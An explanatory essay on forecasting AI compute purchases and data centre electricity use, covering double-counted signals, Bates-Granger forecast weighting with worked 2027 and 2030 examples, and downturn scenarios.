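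Dean's forecast for the end of 2026 may prove too low. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock of chips sold grows by that much during 2026, it will reach 52 million H100-equivalents, 30% more than the 40 million he predicted.

The IEA's forecast closely matched the outcome, but the agency estimated both. It put world data centre electricity use at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put it at 485 in 2025. The agency had also warned that even current consumption was very uncertain, so both figures could be wrong in the same way.

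The Berkeley team lowered its estimates for years before 2024, partly because analysts had reduced their count of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. Its longer-range forecast has been more stable. Berkeley Lab (2025) expected American data centres to use 325–580 terawatt-hours in 2028, and the new central estimate is 464. This compares two forecasts, so it doesn't show whether either is accurate.

Forecasts built by similar methods can still disagree widely. In its 2025 report, the IEA put American data centres' electricity use in 2030 at about 430 terawatt-hours, while Smith and colleagues at Berkeley now expect 649, or 51% more. They attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments. They used data from late 2025, so much of the gap may reflect increases in the industry's plans that year.

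### One plan, counted three times

Suppose Microsoft decides to build a one-gigawatt data centre. It raises its capex guidance, orders chips and asks a utility for a connection. All three figures reflect the same decision, but a forecaster may mistake them for independent confirmation that demand is growing. If Microsoft later cancels the project, all three will be too high.

Averaging forecasts based on these figures would therefore reduce error only slightly. If three forecasts each have a typical error of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 19%, compared with 12% if the errors were independent.

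Published forecasts can also draw on one another. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which estimates world AI compute to 2031, relies heavily on Dean's AI 2027 forecast and on announced data centre projects, so agreement between the two forecasts is weak evidence that Dean is right. Smith and colleagues' shipment data already reflect capital spending, so a planner who starts from those data and then raises the forecast because Amazon has announced a bigger budget may count part of that budget twice.

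A forecaster can avoid this by tracing each figure back to the decision behind it. Capex guidance, chip orders and power requests from the same company should be grouped and given a single weight. Evidence of what companies have already built belongs in a separate group. For example, the IEA tracks data centres by satellite, and found that the capacity of those designed for AI had more than tripled in 18 months. Satellite data can show whether companies are carrying out their plans, but not what they will have built by 2030.

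### Weighting plans against the trend

Suppose a forecaster has one estimate based on company plans and another based on the past trend. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger showed how to weight two forecasts to make the expected squared error as small as possible:

w = (b² − r × a × b) ÷ (a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b)

Here w is the weight on the company-based forecast, and the trend gets 1 − w. The typical error is a for the company-based forecast and b for the trend, and r is the correlation between the two forecasts' errors. If a and b are equal, each forecast gets half the weight. Otherwise the more accurate one gets more.

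The example below predicts how much new AI compute the world will buy in 2027 and in 2030, as a multiple of 2026. The company-based forecast starts from analysts' capex estimates, which largely follow company guidance in the short run. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts hyperscalers' capex at $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and $1.2 trillion in 2030. Somala, of Epoch AI, found that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. If AI chips take a constant share of capex, new compute grows by these factors:

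2027: (1,100 ÷ 777) × 1.49 = 2.1

2030: (1,200 ÷ 777) × 1.49⁴ = 7.6

The trend forecast starts from Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so it puts new compute in 2027 at 2.5 times the 2026 level. Growth at the same rate through 2030 would bring it to 39 times the 2026 level, but hyperscalers would have to spend about $6 trillion that year, even with better chips. Epoch AI argued in May that leading AI developers' compute could keep quadrupling every year only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. The example therefore assumes that spending grows by 68% in 2027, as the trend implies, and that this growth rate then halves each year, which puts new compute in 2030 at 14 times the 2026 level.

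A four-year forecast depends heavily on which trend it extends. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Four years at that rate would multiply compute by 119, three times as much as the newer rate implies.

The errors and correlations in the next table are illustrative guesses. The errors are in natural logarithms because growth compounds. An error of 0.20 means the actual figure is about 22% above the forecast or 18% below it.

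| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Company-based forecast | 2.1× | 7.6× |
| Trend forecast | 2.5× | 14× |
| Company-based error (a) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Trend error (b) | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Correlation (r) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight on company-based forecast (w) | 71% | 23% |
| Combined forecast | 2.2× | 12× |
| Range with a 90% chance | 1.6–3.0× | 4.7–31× |

For 2027 the calculation is:

w = (0.25² − 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.25) ÷ (0.20² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.25) = 0.0375 ÷ 0.0525 = 71%

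The weights apply to the logarithms of the forecasts, so the combined forecast is 2.1^0.71 × 2.5^0.29, or about 2.2. For 2030, the same formula gives 0.12 ÷ 0.52, or 23%.

For 2027, the example assigns the company-based forecast a smaller error than the trend because companies have already ordered many of the chips. Their first capex figures for 2025 and 2026 missed by 10–20% in total, and converting dollars into compute adds some error. The trend did about as well in those two years but would have missed the 2024 surge. For 2030, the example assigns the company-based forecast the larger error. Companies have published hardly any spending plans for that year, so the forecast is mostly guesswork by analysts, who have a poor record on capex.

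Combining the forecasts helps only a little, because their errors are correlated. The combined 2027 forecast has a typical error of 0.19, compared with 0.20 for the company-based forecast alone. If the errors were independent, the combined error would be 0.16. A three-year boom is far too short to estimate the weights precisely, but the exact weights matter even less. Weighting the forecasts equally raises the error from 0.189 to 0.195 for 2027 and from 0.58 to 0.61 for 2030.

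If the correlation in the 2027 example were above 0.8, the formula would give the trend a negative weight. With so little data, a forecaster should set that weight to zero and rely on the company-based forecast alone.

Bates and Granger's method also assumes that neither forecast is consistently too high or too low. A forecaster who expects companies to keep spending more than they first plan should correct the company-based forecast before combining it with the trend. Raising the company-based forecast by 10% would increase the combined forecast for 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4.

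Weighting the two forecasts differently cannot remove an error they share. Both forecasts for 2030 assume that a dollar buys 49% more performance each year. Even in Matsuoka's more favourable case, the price of computing falls by only 25% a year, so a dollar buys 33% more. At that rate, both forecasts would be 36% lower, and the combined forecast would fall from 12 to about 8.

### Allowing for a sharp downturn

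The ranges in the table are based on errors made during a boom, so they don't account for a crash. Smith and colleagues also do not model major shifts in market conditions. Their widest range for 2030, 521–843 terawatt-hours, combines extreme assumptions about chips and how people use them. The IEA's 2025 report includes a "Headwinds" case, in which people adopt AI more slowly and data centre electricity use levels off at about 700 terawatt-hours, roughly 40% below the report's main forecast for 2035. The IEA doesn't say how likely this case is.

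Forecasters have reason to take a downturn seriously. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* noted in June 2026 that hyperscalers' capex was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares, so a loss of investor confidence could quickly reduce their building. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also lists investor sentiment among the things that could break current trends. However, Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

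The simplest way to include a downturn is to treat it as a separate scenario with its own probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one begins. The chance of at least one by 2030 is then:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Suppose also that a downturn cut 2027 spending by a third. Better chips would offset the cut, so the world would buy about as much new compute as in 2026. If a downturn left 2030 spending at half its 2026 level, new compute that year would be about 2.5 times the 2026 amount. These numbers are also illustrative.

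| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a downturn | 2.2× | 12× |
| Forecast in a downturn | 1.0× | 2.5× |
| Probability of a downturn | 10% | 34% |
| Probability-weighted average | 2.1× | 9× |
| Range with a 90% chance | 1.0–3.0× | 2.5–28× |

The average for 2027 barely changes, but the bottom of the range falls from 1.6 to 1.0, which would mean a year without growth. A chip maker that looked only at the average would see little reason to prepare for that. The 2030 average of 9 is not the central forecast in either scenario, so a grid planner would do better to ask which power lines would be worth building at 2.5 and which only at 12.

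The probability of a downturn matters more than fine adjustments to the weights. If the yearly chance were 20%, the chance of at least one downturn by 2030 would be 59%, and the downturn forecast would become the more likely of the two. There have been too few past booms to tell which figure is better. The example may also exaggerate a downturn's effect on 2030, because spending could recover by then, and the cloud pause of 2019 lasted less than a year.

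Installed compute keeps growing even if annual purchases stop growing. Suppose the world has bought 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, including 32 million that year. If a downturn holds purchases at 32 million in 2027, the total still rises by 62%, ignoring chips that owners retire. Without a downturn, it would more than double. But if demand fell below capacity, counting chips would no longer be enough to forecast compute use.
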